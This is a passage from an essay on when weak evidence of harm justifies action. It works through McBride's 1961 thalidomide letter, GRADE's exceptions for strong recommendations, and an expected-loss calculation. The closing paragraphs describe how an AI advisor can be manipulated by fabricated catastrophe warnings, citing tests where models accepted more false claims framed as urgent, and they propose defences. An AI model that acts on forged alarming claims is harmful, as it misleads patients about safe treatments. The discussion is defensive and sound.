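The harm that excessive scepticism can do is easier to see in the case of thalidomide, because that question is settled and these three disputes are not yet fully settled. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride sent The Lancet a letter of three short paragraphs, reproduced in UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016). McBride wrote that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, as a sedative or for morning sickness, had multiple severe abnormalities, and he asked whether any readers had seen the same. He did not say how many women had taken the drug or how he had counted the cases, and he described no control group.

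The warning was correct. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children between 1957 and 1962, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had independently linked the drug to birth defects. In *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (1962), he answered McBride's question by reporting 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken it.

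Thalidomide left the British market two weeks before the letter, so the letter did not cause its withdrawal. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* recounts that both doctors had warned the manufacturer, which withdrew the drug only after newspapers published the reports. McBride had prescribed it freely because a company representative had been so convincing.

A GRADE assessor would have rated the letter's evidence very low, as with almost any case series. The rule for large effects probably would not have raised the rating, because assessors must first consider the reasons for rating down, and they can raise a rating by two levels only when the evidence has no serious problems of bias or precision.

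Lenz's full investigation would have received a much higher grade. Lenz compared how often the defects occurred in children whose mothers had taken the drug with the rate expected in the general population, where they were almost unheard of. An effect that large could raise such evidence from low to high without a randomised trial. But an advisor that waited for such a careful follow-up would have ignored the first warning.

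McBride's later career is a reason not to believe every such warning. In 1981 he tried to show that Debendox, another drug for morning sickness, also caused birth defects. Later research found no such effect, and his work led to a case over falsified data. An advisor that trusted the second warning because McBride had been right about thalidomide would have turned women away from a safe drug.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

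GRADE discourages strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence because a panel unsure of the benefits and harms can hardly be sure which is greater, as *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains. GRADE allows exceptions in five situations where a panel would have little to regret if later studies proved it wrong. A table by Guyatt in MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* gives examples.

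| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The illness threatens life and the treatment may save it | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a lung-scarring disease |
| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper one | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy for an early stomach lymphoma |
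| Two options work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Against the riskier one | Newer anticoagulants for women planning a pregnancy |
| The treatment may do catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

Thalidomide belongs in the last row. In 1961, a panel that took McBride's letter seriously could have rated the evidence very low and still strongly recommended that pregnant women avoid the drug. An advisor that ignored all very-low evidence would have kept recommending the drug.

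### When a weak warning is worth acting on

A small calculation shows why the exception makes sense. Let going without relief from nausea count as a loss of 1 and a severe birth defect as a loss of 1,000. Suppose that the drug, if it is harmful at all, harms one baby in five, as McBride's figures suggested. If *p* is the probability that the drug is harmful, then

expected loss from taking the drug = *p* × 0.2 × 1,000 = 200*p*

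Stopping costs 1, so a woman should stop when *p* is above 0.5%.

Suppose that *p* is 0.2%, or odds of 1 to 499, before anyone raises an alarm. If the drug is harmful, an observant obstetrician has perhaps a 50% chance of noticing and publishing a letter. If it is harmless, a chance cluster might still lead to such a letter 5% of the time. The letter then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises *p* to about 2%. All these numbers are illustrative.

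| Situation | Probability of harm | Expected loss, taking the drug | Loss, stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 0.2% | 0.4 | 1 |
| After a warning with a ratio of 1.5 | 0.3% | 0.6 | 1 |
| After McBride's letter, with a ratio of 10 | 2.0% | 3.9 | 1 |
| The same letter about an essential drug | 2.0% | 3.9 | 50 |

Stopping the drug is the right choice after the letter, even though the drug is still 98% likely to be harmless. Only one in about 51 such warnings would be true. But a woman who heeded all 51 would lose 51 units of comfort, which is less than the expected 200 units of harm from ignoring them all. In the last row, the patient badly needs the drug, perhaps to prevent seizures, and the same letter does not justify stopping it. The letter would still be a good reason to look for more evidence quickly and to ask a doctor about alternatives.

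Most people lose little by cutting down on sugar, so even uncertain harm may justify it. The NutriRECS panel thought that people would lose more by giving up meat than they would likely gain, though a reader with other tastes can put a different number into the formula. In gender care, both treating and not treating may cause serious losses, and people disagree about how large those losses are, so the formula cannot settle the dispute.

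An advisor that acts on weakly supported warnings needs protection against false ones, because anyone can make up a catastrophe. In the Mount Sinai tests, models accepted slightly more fabricated claims when the prompt included a warning that ignoring them could have serious consequences. The advisor should therefore estimate the severity of the harm and the downsides of stopping from sources other than the document containing the warning, because otherwise a forger could always get it to act by describing a worse disaster.

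To justify stopping a drug, a warning must also be rarer for harmless drugs than for harmful ones. With these numbers, McBride's letter justifies stopping only if fewer than about 20% of harmless drugs attract such letters. If language models made alarming case reports so common that half of all harmless drugs had one, such letters would be as common for harmless drugs as for harmful ones (a ratio of 1), and McBride's should no longer change the decision. An advisor could recover some of the lost information by checking that the doctor and the patients exist, and by searching for a second report from someone who saw different patients, as Lenz did.
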